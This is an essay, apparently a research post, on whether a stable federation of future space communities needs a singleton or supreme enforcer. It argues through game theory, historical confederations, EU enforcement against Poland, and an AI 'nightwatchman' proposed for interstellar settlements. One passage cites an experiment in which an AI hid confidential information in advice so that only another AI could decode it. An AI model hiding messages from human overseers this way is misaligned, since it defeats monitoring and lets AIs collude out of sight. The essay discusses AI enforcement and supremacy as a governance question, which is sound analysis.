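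Tang agreed with much of this. If a heavily armed outsider arrives and nobody can punish it, Tang said, whoever saved resources by neglecting the common good ends up taking over. Both wanted a stable system at the top that stops very bad things and leaves room for other agents to flourish, but they disagreed about how to build it. Tang would build upward from local communities, settling each moral conflict slightly above the level where it arose but never at the very top. plex was not confident that such an order would avoid slowly decaying into something bad.

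plex describes the Minds as having shared values and a readiness to unite against a defector. The readiness alone can't be enough for a singleton, because Saint-Pierre's congress would have had it too, and nobody would call that a singleton. So it must be mainly the shared values that make the Minds a singleton. The ten communities agree on three rules and little else, so they don't have such shared values.

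### A weak thesis and a strong one

Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include the Culture. He says that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those values together with everyone who holds them would be an "agency" and form a singleton.

Bostrom also describes a singleton consisting only of a moral code, which requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor each other well enough, outsiders gain by adopting it too, until everyone has. He counts this as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across the whole society. The EA Forum's entry is similarly broad, and requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

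On this reading the thesis is nearly true by definition. A stable federation without a ruler would rely on self-enforcing rules, and Bostrom's code is little more than a set of such rules. Three prohibitions may not amount to goal-oriented behaviour, but a joint response to an attack is coordinated and has a goal, so the distinction is hard to make. If the thesis is true by definition, the ten communities can't use it to decide how to enforce their rules, because they could leave all enforcement to the members and still call the result a singleton.

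A weak thesis is that every stable federation needs some coordinated enforcement, and a stronger one is that every stable federation contains one agency that no coalition of members could defeat. Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words supports only the weak thesis, since several members could share the power to enforce. The strong thesis is more interesting because it implies that every lasting federation has one agency that rules the rest.

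A small calculation shows how much room there is between them. Give each of the ten communities one unit of force and add a joint patrol with F units of its own. Assume that the larger side wins, and that a coalition of k members has to fight the patrol together with all the remaining members. The coalition wins if

k > F + (10 − k).

The winners divide the losers' territories equally. The patrol could also turn on the members and subdue them one at a time while the rest stand by, adding each victim's force to its own. The last column gives how many members it must subdue before it is stronger than all the rest combined.

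| Patrol's force | Smallest coalition that can win | Gain per coalition member, in territories | Members the patrol must subdue to become supreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.67 | No patrol |
| 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | None | None | 0 |

Only the patrol with 11 units satisfies the strong thesis. A patrol with 7 units is already enough to make conquest not worthwhile, since nine communities would have to fight eight units of force to gain a ninth of a territory each. But any eight members acting together could defeat that patrol, so the strong thesis is false in this simple model. People might still believe it because each increase in the patrol's force brings it closer to supremacy. The members of a federation with a strong patrol have to react to its first or second abuse, or they may lose the ability to react.

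Three questions help to tell whether a real enforcer has crossed the line.

*Can it change the rules alone?* An enforcer is still the members' agent if it needs their consent to add a fourth rule to the compact, but it rules them if it can add the rule even when all ten object.

The most direct test of the strong thesis is whether the members can actually dissolve the patrol. A legal right to shut it down doesn't meet this test if the patrol can refuse.

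*Can the enforcer act when the members disagree?* Suppose five communities think a new base is a weapon and five think it is a telescope. An alliance would probably do nothing, while an independent enforcer would act on its own finding. This ability alone is weak evidence of a singleton, since many courts decide disputed cases and could still be abolished.

| Arrangement | Can it change the rules alone? | Can the members dissolve it? | Can it act when they disagree? |
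|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance without a joint force | No | Yes, by not turning up | Only the willing members act |
| Patrol of three units with an independent commander | Not against united members | Yes | Yes |
| Automated system stronger than all ten | Depends on its design | No | Yes |
| The Culture, as plex describes it | No single Mind can | Yes, if enough Minds changed their values | Serious disagreement is rare |
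| Universal moral code | No | Yes, if enough followers desert it | No |

By these tests, the automated system is the only clear case of a supreme enforcer. It could be one even if it were unable to change any rule, because the members could never remove it. Bostrom likewise allows for a superintelligent singleton that only guarantees certain background conditions, such as security, and that the people living under it hardly ever notice.

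### What a singleton costs

The difference between the two theses matters because a singleton has serious drawbacks, some of which Bostrom lists. The main one is that it might be bad. A state can also turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilisation does too.

A world of many states has ways of limiting such failures. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, or others may invade or intervene. Its people can emigrate, technology from abroad can reach it, and more successful countries show its citizens that things could be different. None of this works inside a bad singleton, because nothing exists outside it. A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies within it, but that variety would depend on the singleton remaining good.

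Some singletons would also need extra layers of bureaucracy, and Bostrom leaves open whether these would use more resources than coordination saves. Creating a singleton can be dangerous, particularly if one nation tries to do it by force while others still have significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be risky and take substantial resources.

A universal moral code would share the main drawback of a single enforcing power. If everyone adopts the same mistaken code and punishes those who depart from it, no neighbour is left to show that another way is possible. The alliance and the weaker patrols are safer in this respect, because their members agree only on a few prohibitions and can make their own separate mistakes about everything else.

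### Could a singleton hold together?

Palladium claims that minds and polities are always divided, and it makes several other arguments against singletons. One is that values lose their meaning as they succeed in changing the world. Americans in the eighteenth century knew fairly well what they meant by liberty, but the concept has become ambiguous in the world it helped to create. A singleton that transformed its surroundings much faster would run into this problem sooner.

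Another part of the argument is that any large agent needs specialised sub-agencies, such as military branches and intelligence services, which compete for resources even if they share the same ultimate values. An ordinary state can hold them together by pointing to an enemy, but a singleton has none, so its factions would turn on each other.

The last part of the argument is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years trying to design agents that would provably keep their values and cooperate with copies of themselves. According to Palladium, they failed, and results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems suggest that the obstacle is fundamental, because no consistent system seems able to fully model its own consequences.

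Bostrom's note, written 18 years earlier, contains a partial reply. He allows for variety inside a singleton, so its parts need not agree about everything. He also warns against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. An enforcer of three rules has to stay united only about those rules. Its values may be narrow enough to survive changes that would leave a government unsure how to apply its views about liberty, although even "attack" could become unclear if communities started to influence each other in new ways.

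The mathematical argument doesn't fully support Palladium's conclusion. Gödel's theorem shows that a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Similarly, a machine may keep its goals even if it can't prove that it will. The failure of one research programme shows that nobody knows how to build a provably stable agent. That is a good reason not to rely on one, particularly since an undetected flaw in a supreme enforcer could be impossible to correct.

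The argument about factions seems the most serious, because it doesn't depend on human weakness or on proofs. An enforcer spread across a planetary system would have many parts, which might end up with different information and interests. Copies of one program with the same goals have much less to fight over than a navy and a treasury do, but only as long as the copies stay the same.

If Palladium and the strong thesis are both right, no federation can be stable, because each would need a singleton and no singleton would last. Palladium more or less accepts this conclusion and expects everlasting struggle. But it also says that internal diplomacy keeps the peace among factions for as long as peace suits their material incentives. If those incentives could be made to last, the same diplomacy might keep the peace among ten communities with no singleton above them.

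## The case that members can enforce the rules among themselves

Ten communities around one star will be neighbours for a very long time, so a member that breaks the compact must keep living beside others who remember the breach. Game theory gives fairly precise conditions under which this is enough to sustain a rule without a central enforcer.

### A repeated game

In each period, say a year, any two members each choose whether to keep or break the compact, and each one's payoff depends on both choices.

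| | The other keeps the compact | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for keeping the compact | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for breaking it | 5 | 1 |

If they met for only one year, both would break the compact, because each would get more by breaking it, whatever the other did. Each would get 1, but if both had kept it, each would have got 3.

Now suppose they meet every year, and each keeps the compact until the other breaks it, then stops cooperating for good. Let the discount factor δ be the weight a member gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A member with δ = 0.9 values 10 units next year as much as 9 units now. Keeping the compact for ever is then worth

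3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Breaking it brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

After multiplying both sides by (1 − δ), keeping the compact is at least as good whenever 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

This is a low bar. A member only has to care half as much about next year as about this one.

The calculation assumes that the other member notices the violation within the year. If the violation stays hidden for k years, the violator collects 5 each year, and its total (again multiplied by 1 − δ) becomes 5 − 4δ^k. The condition is now δ^k ≥ 1/2.

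| Years before the other finds out | Smallest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 |

In other words, the violation has to be detected before the member's concern for the future has fallen by half. That concern takes about 69 years to halve if the member discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and nearly 700 years at 0.1 per cent. Minds that expect to live for millions of years might be very patient, so superintelligence could make this condition easier to meet. But it could also make violations much easier to hide, and news of them would take years to travel between stars.

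The game describes slow theft fairly well, such as a community siphoning ice from a neighbour's asteroid. It describes a community secretly building weapons inside a moon less well, because that community gains nothing while it hides and hopes to leave the others unable to respond. The condition holds only if the punishers survive the first attack. If that attack has a probability w of winning, after which the violator collects 5 for ever, δ must be at least 1 / (2(1 − w)). When w is 1/2, δ would have to be at least 1, and no real member is that patient.

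Peace is also only one possible outcome. If each member expects the other to break the compact every year, each does best by breaking it too, and that outcome is as self-enforcing as peace.

### Why bystanders would punish

If ten members all stopped cooperating with one another after a single violation, the eight bystanders would suffer along with the violator and its victim. The bystanders would do better to punish only the violator, but each would prefer to leave the punishment to the others.

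Before the rise of the state, European merchants faced a similar problem when they dealt with strangers from distant towns, who might cheat them and never return. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that honest trade can survive even if no two traders meet often, provided that everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. The next trader to meet a cheat punishes him for cheating somebody else. A cheat who accepts one round of punishment returns to good standing.

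With the payoffs used above, a violator gains 2 in the year of the violation. The next year it has to keep the compact while its partner does not, so it gets 0 instead of 3. The violation brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2, which means δ must be at least two-thirds. Forgiveness therefore requires a bit more patience than permanent punishment.

The bystander has two reasons to punish in this model. The first is that punishing is profitable, because it means cheating someone who is behaving honestly. This would be dangerous among the ten communities, since a licence to plunder offenders gives everyone a reason to accuse a rich neighbour. The second reason, which applies better to the communities, is that a trader who fails to punish when he should becomes a target himself, as does anyone who spares him, and so on without end. These threats work only if everyone knows who was supposed to punish whom.

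The number of members matters less than one might expect. In a draft paper on federations, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, study n states that can each pay 1 into a common fund. The fund multiplies the money by a factor θ and shares the result equally. If all of them stop paying after the first default, they keep paying in the meantime as long as

δ ≥ (n − θ) / (θ(n − 1)).

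With θ = 1.5, two members need a discount factor of 0.33, ten need 0.63, and a million need only 0.67. In this model everyone can see who has paid, and the two economists expect cooperation to be much harder when members can't. So whether there are ten communities or ten thousand, knowing who has paid is probably a bigger problem than the number of members.

### Judges without soldiers

Milgrom, North and Weingast also asked how traders could cooperate if they know nothing about a stranger's past. Their answer is a judge who keeps records and has no power to make anyone pay. It works in a few steps:

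- Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If he has, they don't trade.
- A trader who is cheated can complain, at a further cost, but only if he paid the first fee.
- If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but then the debt stays on the record and nobody will deal with him again.

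Measure everything in units of the profit from one honest deal. Let Q be the fee, C the cost of complaining, α the profit from cheating, J the damages, and f(J) what paying them costs the cheat, which includes losses in selling and transferring his property. The system holds together if and only if

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The right-hand side is the minimum damages needed to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile. The left-hand side is the value of all future trade, and if the damages exceed it, the cheat will leave. In one example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs as much as three honest deals earn, and half of any property is lost when it changes hands. Honest trade still survives if δ is at least 0.9.

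For the ten communities, the equivalent would be an inspectorate that visits moons, hears complaints and publishes what it finds. It would need ships and instruments but no weapons. This design is attractive because a body with no force of its own can't take over.

But the record is useful only if it is accurate. Milgrom and colleagues show that honest traders may refuse to pay off a judge who threatens to slander them, since whoever pays once will have to pay again. They think the hardest case is a cheat who bribes the judge to hide a debt. Such a cheat has something to offer, and a community secretly preparing for conquest could offer an inspector far more than a lifetime of fees.

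Advanced AI might also hide violations where no inspector would look. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. Asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the hidden message, but a second AI worked it out. If their AIs could communicate this way, six communities might plan a joint attack in messages that the other four could read but not understand.

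The historical evidence for judges without force is also in dispute. Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled their judge partly on the Champagne fairs, the centre of international trade in Europe around 1200. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), found that public institutions rather than private ones enforced contracts there. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* that some research casts doubt on whether the merchants' legal code existed at all. Even Milgrom, North and Weingast say in their original article that the fairs controlled who could enter and that cheats caught there went to jail. It seems best to treat the model as a proof that such a system could work, without assuming that one did.

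Even if the three economists are right about the fairs, enforcement by members may not last. They write that states eventually took over because state enforcement was cheaper. A state can seize a debtor's property, so traders no longer have to pay to find out about each other. A federation that starts with a weak inspectorate might move towards a strong central enforcer in the same way. Nobody would have to seize power, since the members might choose each step to save money.

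### Resisting the enforcer

De Figueiredo and Weingast say that every federation has to stop its members from leaving the work to each other and stop its centre from overwhelming them. Measures that help with one of these problems usually make the other worse.

Suppose the patrol with seven units of force, which any eight of the ten communities could defeat together, seizes one community's territory. That community needs seven others to join it. Joining is fairly safe for each of them if the rest join too, but otherwise it means fighting seven units of force almost alone, so each will decide based on what it expects the others to do. All of them may resist, or none may, and either way each member's expectation turns out to be correct.

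Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applies this idea to rulers and citizens. In his model, a ruler finds it in his interest to respect citizens' rights when they can coordinate to resist violations. Written rules can help citizens coordinate because everyone knows in advance what counts as a violation. Game theorists call such a rule a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

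This is a reason to write the compact in clear rules. Under a rule that no patrol ship may enter a member's territory without six votes, all ten communities will recognise a breach, and each will know that the others do too. If the patrol is only required to act reasonably, they will spend the crucial days arguing about whether it did. Even a clear rule might fail if the patrol picked an unpopular victim and shared the spoils with some of the other members. Weingast likewise finds that differences between citizens make the coordination problem hard to solve without some central device.

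De Figueiredo and Weingast give an example from China. After the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take back the control over taxes that the provinces had gained in the reform years. At a meeting of governors, the governor of Guangdong refused. So many of the others sided with him that Li Peng had to give in, even though the central government had an army and the provinces did not.

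A ruler may even have reasons to accept such limits. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson (2019), a leader competing for power needs supporters, who worry that he won't pay them once he has won. He can recruit more of them if he organises them into a court that could remove him from power. This result depends on the leader needing people, as Li Peng needed provincial officials to collect his taxes. An automated patrol that repairs its own ships and makes its own fuel would not need the ten communities for anything, so they could not restrain it by withholding anything.

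Some common rules are much easier to uphold because nobody gains by breaking them. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, describe how the International Telecommunication Union has set technical standards among sovereign states since 1865. They propose a similar "survival layer" for settlements on Mars, with a shared distress channel and standard life-support connectors. Even bitter competitors would want this, because a settlement whose air system fails can get help only if its neighbour's equipment fits. (The proposal assumes that all settlers remain under the jurisdiction of states on Earth.) The ten communities could probably agree on a common format for inspection reports for the same reason. A ban on conquest would be harder to uphold, because a successful conqueror gains from breaking it.

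### Small penalties and nested bodies

The best-known evidence that people can govern themselves comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied farmers, herders and fishers who shared water, pasture or fishing grounds. Some of their arrangements had lasted for centuries. She listed eight design principles that the lasting ones had in common, including clear boundaries, rules that users can help to change, and monitors who answer to the users.

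Another principle is graduated sanctions. A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, which grows if the offender continues. In the irrigation communities around Valencia, Spain, for example, fines were low even though stealing water in a drought could be very profitable.

The repeated game helps explain why a small penalty for a first offence might work better than harsh punishment. Suppose the ten communities end all cooperation after any violation, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of being wrongly blamed for one. The chance that peace survives for 50 years is then 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent. A small penalty does less damage when it is imposed by mistake. It also leaves offenders with something to lose, so they still have a reason to behave.

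A small penalty does nothing against a first offence that wins the war. The ten members would probably need mild penalties for offences like trespass and a full joint response to hidden weapons.

Ostrom also found that larger systems tended to have small groups nested inside bigger ones. If three communities share a moon, they could settle disputes over it themselves and involve the other seven only if that fails. Neighbours notice violations sooner, which makes k smaller. In some irrigation systems monitoring took almost no effort, because a farmer waiting for his turn could see whether the farmer before him had taken too long.

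The main objection is that many of Ostrom's cases sat inside states. One of her principles is that governments must not challenge the users' right to organise, which assumes there is a government. A Spanish farmer who grew rich could not hire an army and take over the valley, because Spain would have stopped him. The village rules only had to stop people from taking too much water. The ten communities have to prevent both overuse and takeovers, and Ostrom's evidence is strong only for preventing overuse.

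### Leagues of free states

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a league of states with no government above them and gave two reasons to expect it to last. First, the citizens of a republic have to consent to a war, and they will hesitate because they have to fight and pay for it. Second, if one powerful republic formed a league, others could join it one at a time. Still, he called the league only a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and thought war could break out again at any time. Advanced AI weakens his first reason, because citizens have much less cause to object if machines do the fighting and the work that pays for it.

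In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are unsafe both in anarchy, where nothing restrains their neighbours, and in hierarchy, where nothing restrains their ruler. Republics offer a third kind of order, in which the parts restrain one another and the centre. Deudney thinks people need more restraint when they can do more damage to each other, so more destructive technology calls for a tighter union. His main example is the United States between the Constitution and the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the central government had only a small army. That union lasted about 70 years and ended in a very bloody war, so it is mixed evidence that such an order is stable. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues against large-scale space settlement, partly because he expects the settled worlds to threaten each other.

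### Thirteen states and an empty treasury

Before the Constitution, the American states tried something close to pure enforcement by members. Ruppert (2015) explains in *Coercive Powers Amendment* that under the Articles of Confederation, Congress was to pay its expenses from a common treasury that the states filled in proportion to the value of their land. Congress could not tax anyone and could only send each state a request for money, called a requisition. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* adds that Congress could not make laws for individuals or enforce the laws it made for states.

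The states were formally required to pay. The text of the August 1786 requisition, reproduced by Documenting the American South, describes it as "obligatory on the States". The circular sent to state governors with it shows what this obligation meant in practice.

| Account of the requisitions | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Requested since September 1782 | 11,977,062 |
| Paid in coin by the end of 1783 | 1,329,009 |
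| Paid in coin from then to June 1786 | 1,382,995 |
| Paid in interest certificates from then to June 1786 | 741,806 |
| Unpaid | 8,523,252 |

The states had paid 29 per cent of the total, but that total apparently includes $3.8 million that Congress requested only in August 1786, after the count ended. Without that request, they had paid about 42 per cent, or 33 per cent counting only coin. According to the circular, the coin received over two and a half years left Congress $39,032 for its other debts after it had paid for its own government. The circular warned that without a better system the confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved".

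Some of this was inability to pay, since gold and silver coins were scarce throughout the states, according to Financial History (2015). But the incentives were also bad. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia complaining that "the probable delinquency of other States has been the pretext for non-compliance". This is the bad outcome of the repeated game, in which everyone defaults because they expect the others to default.

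Attempts to fix the system failed too. Congress twice proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports, but neither plan got the consent of all 13 states, which any national tax needed (Larson 2015, *Debt and Democracy*). In 1781 a committee that included James Madison proposed letting Congress use force against states that did not pay, but Congress never adopted the idea. By 1787 Madison had given it up, because using force against a whole state would look more like war than punishment. The new Constitution let the national government tax individuals directly, so it no longer had to coerce states to collect revenue.

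Under the Articles of Confederation, the United States was better at keeping peace among the states than at raising money from them. When Connecticut and Pennsylvania both claimed the Wyoming Valley, a court set up under the Articles decided for Pennsylvania in 1782. Connecticut accepted the ruling, although settlers in the valley kept fighting. This suggests that members may obey a prohibition while neglecting a duty to contribute every year.

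This is only partly good news for the ten communities. Their compact consists almost entirely of prohibitions, but enforcing them requires members to pay for inspections and send ships against an attacker. These contributions are effectively requisitions, and if members treat them as the American states treated theirs, there will be no means of enforcing the prohibitions.

The Americans already knew which states had failed to pay, because the circular came with a schedule of what each state owed, but nothing happened to the states on it. Superintelligent AI wouldn't solve this by identifying who hadn't paid, since better information doesn't help if there is no penalty. AI could help more if it made everyone so rich that an adequate defence cost almost nothing, or if members could hand over their contributions in advance in a form they couldn't take back. The American case is weak evidence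 about violent members, because no state was trying to conquer the other twelve.

### The European Union and Poland

The European Union also has no army to use against its members, but it has found a better way to collect what they owe. Its dispute with Poland began after the government led by the Law and Justice party created a disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court that could punish judges for their rulings. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber, and Poland did not comply.

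Eunews (2025) reports that in 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Poland to pay a fine of €1 million a day. The fine ran from 3 November 2021. According to the court, a Polish law of June 2022 met much of the order, and the court halved the daily amount from 21 April 2023. The fine ended in June 2023. At those rates it came to more than €550 million.

Poland refused to pay any of it. The European Commission, which runs the EU's budget, then deducted the money from funds it owed Poland. Euronews (2025) describes Poland as a large recipient of EU money for farming and regional development, so the Commission had plenty to deduct from. Poland went to court to recover the €320 million deducted for the period after its new law, and lost in February 2025. The government that had replaced Law and Justice blamed its predecessor for the fine but still planned to appeal (Notes from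 Poland, *EU court upholds €320m rule-of-law fine issued against Poland under former government*, 2025).

A smaller case shows that the EU can collect fines even from a government that refuses to pay them. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop work at the Turów coal mine near the Czech border while it considered a complaint. Poland refused, saying that the power plant next to the mine produced 7 per cent of the country's electricity. The court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day. Poland refused to pay that too, so the Commission deducted the money, €68.5 million according to Notes from Poland. The Court of Justice dismissed Poland's last appeal on 22 January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Turów mine*.

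The fines did not make Poland obey promptly. The mine stayed open despite the fine, and the dispute ended in 2022 when Poland reached an agreement with the Czech Republic. In the judges' case, Poland put up with a fine of €1 million a day, less than 0.1 per cent of its economic output, for months. The EU was also withholding billions of euros in Covid recovery money, which Courthouse News says is why Poland gave in. This larger threat seems to have had more effect than the fine, though the new law still didn't fully satisfy the court.

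The EU's strongest political penalty, suspending a member's voting rights, was not a serious threat to Poland or Hungary. It requires all the other members to agree that there is a serious and persistent breach, and the two countries promised to block it for each other. The EU later adopted a rule that lets a weighted majority of governments suspend payments to a member, and used it in December 2022 to freeze about €6.3 billion for Hungary. In June 2024 the EU's court also fined Hungary €200 million plus €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling on asylum. Hungary didn't pay the fines, so the Commission began deducting the money from its EU funds. The weakness of the voting-rights penalty suggests that if a joint response among the ten communities needs nine votes, a community planning a violation would need only one ally to block it.

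The contrast with the American confederation is mostly about who holds the money. Congress had to ask the states for it, while the Commission could pay Poland less. A federation could copy this by asking every member for a deposit. In the repeated game, a member with δ = 0.4 is too impatient to keep the compact. If it also loses a deposit worth 1.67 when the others discover a violation a year later, keeping the compact becomes just as good as breaking it. That deposit is only slightly more than half of what one year of peace is worth, so a fairly small deposit can remove an impatient member's incentive to break the compact.

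Poland was also an unusually easy member to punish. It wanted to stay in the EU, and it had no prospect of taking the EU's money by force. Its own courts and officials applied EU law every day. A member that wants to leave can do so legally, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, and the EU can then no longer pressure it by withholding future payments. Losing access to a common budget might hardly matter to a community whose AI can produce almost everything it needs.

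Deposits would work better against such a community if they were something it couldn't replace, such as territory or the only copy of something it values. They would also have to be kept where it couldn't reach them. If one central vault held all ten deposits, whoever controlled it could threaten every member at once. The communities could avoid this by spreading each deposit among the other nine. The holders would then have some reason to invent violations, so the inspectors would need to be able to clear members who were falsely accused as well as catch real violators.

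## The case for a limited enforcer inside every settlement

The ten communities can deter one another partly because they live close together. Suppose one of them sends a probe to found a settlement at another star. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that nobody left behind could hold the settlement to the rules, so the enforcer has to travel with the settlers.

### Why punishment would come too late

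Neither news nor force can travel faster than light. If the settlement is four light-years away and the others send a fleet at half the speed of light as soon as they hear of a violation, the fleet arrives 12 years after the event. If the violation is in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, the fleet arrives 7.5 million years later. In the repeated game, a threat that distant would deter only a member that discounts the future by less than about one part in ten million a year.

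Governments have no experience with delays this long. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's point that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. Nobody knows how quickly an empire loses control as the delay grows, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

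Defence dominance protects peaceful and rogue settlements equally well from conquest, so neighbours who learn of an atrocity might be unable to stop it even if they were willing to make the sacrifices.

Long-distance bargains are also hard to enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl. From space, a computer running copies of Earl may look the same as one running hedonium. Even if Earl finds out that Andy has cheated, the news will be two million years old, and Earl will have kept his side of the deal the whole time.

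A treaty alone may not be enough to prevent the worst dangers. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests a "Planck Collider Treaty" between civilisations, similar to the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, to keep them from damaging their cosmic surroundings with extremely powerful particle colliders. If a country tests a bomb in secret, the other signatories survive and can respond, but a large enough collider accident would kill them.

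### What the nightwatchman would do

Forethought took the idea from the space supplement to *AI 2040*, and other people had already proposed similar systems. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a single night watchman for Earth, which the leading powers would build to get through the arrival of superintelligence. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the machine would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the machine would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers could later change its duties or retire it by consensus.

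Forethought's nightwatchman has to work where no major power can supervise it. It would enforce a universal code with three rules:

- Respect property rights, including other people's claims to resources in space.
- Do not destroy the universe.
- Do not create astronomical suffering.

Within these limits, the inhabitants could govern themselves however they liked. Unlike the compact, the code includes no right to leave, so a settlement could trap its residents as long as their suffering was not astronomical.

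Probes leaving the solar system would have to carry a nightwatchman, though Forethought would exempt slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves, since they pose no threat. The nightwatchman has to be aboard the first probe that could win a race for space or cause a catastrophe across a galaxy, because a settlement founded without one might outrun or overpower any nightwatchman sent later. This may mean delaying the first launches until people have settled on the rules and technology is near its limits, because it is hard to guard against weapons nobody has thought of yet.

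After arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the whole settlement. It would monitor industrial growth and check that every new superintelligence either shared its goals or could not interfere. The joint patrol of seven units, which any eight of the ten communities could defeat, would be too weak, because a single successful revolt could free the settlement permanently if no outside help was coming.

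The nightwatchman spreads by stopping any probe that doesn't carry a copy of it. Each new settlement therefore starts with its own enforcer, which applies the same rule to the next generation of probes. The nightwatchman would also hold back probes that break any rules people have made against racing. Earl and Andy could ask their local nightwatchmen to monitor and enforce their bargain. Forethought tentatively adds that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

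Legitimate authorities could update the rules by sending messages. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, each nightwatchman would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all of them would learn to look for it. Forethought expects few such discoveries, because science will probably have advanced very far before settlement begins. It does not specify who would get to vote. Messages can't travel faster than light, so two settlements 50,000 light-years apart could live under different versions of the code for 50,000 years after a vote. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre.

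This expansion might also let the nightwatchmen switch themselves off. Once settlers have reached every star system they can, and the galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing can pass between them, a disaster in one galaxy can no longer spread to the others. On some plausible cosmological theories, most lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of all people would ever live under surveillance. But gravity holds the stars of a galaxy together, so a rogue system could still harm its neighbours. Forethought also concedes that switching off would leave nothing to prevent astronomical suffering.

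### A race that burns the prize

Even if no settlement can conquer another, Forethought thinks one could still do enormous harm in three ways, including by starting a race for unclaimed resources.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlement as a wave in which "seeds" land near a star, grow into a colony and launch more seeds. If nobody enforces property rights over unsettled stars, natural selection determines who ends up at the front. In Hanson's model, colonists who stay to enjoy their gains fall behind, and only those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading edge. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are the ones best at racing, whatever the founders wanted. Forethought calls the value systems that win this race "locusts" and worries that they would burn much of a star's energy to push their probes slightly closer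 to the speed of light.

It is quite unclear how much would be lost. *Space races* notes that Hanson's settlers move in short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas long-range settlement needs only a few. *Relativistic Colonization* recounts an argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Most of the outcome would then depend on the people who launch the first probes, and they could agree on rules beforehand. Hanson (2008) likewise says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

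The race to claim stars is a good reason to agree on rules before anyone leaves. It is a weaker reason to keep an enforcer in every settlement for billions of years, because the race ends once the stars have owners. The owners would still need protection, but under defence dominance they could mostly protect themselves.

### Catastrophes that spread

The argument for near-perfect enforcement rests mainly on disasters that start in one place and destroy everyone. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) lists ten "galactic x-risks", events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Stone, then a PhD student, roughly estimated how likely each was to be possible and how likely it was to end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied to several of these risks.

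| Risk | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? | Finnveden's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that hunt civilisations | 100% | 75% | Advanced societies could find and destroy them early |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Possible in principle is not the same as possible to trigger |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | |
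| Time travel | 10% | 50% | |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | Too broad, and need not spread from one place |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Defence probably beats attack |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defence probably beats attack |

Stone thinks that destructive technology eventually defeats any defence. Finnveden puts the chance of this below half. He argues that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, very distant target, which the defender can move unpredictably to spoil the aim. He calls this just one argument and isn't very confident in it. If he is right, though, a well-armed settlement could survive most of the dangers on the list, and vacuum decay becomes the main worry.

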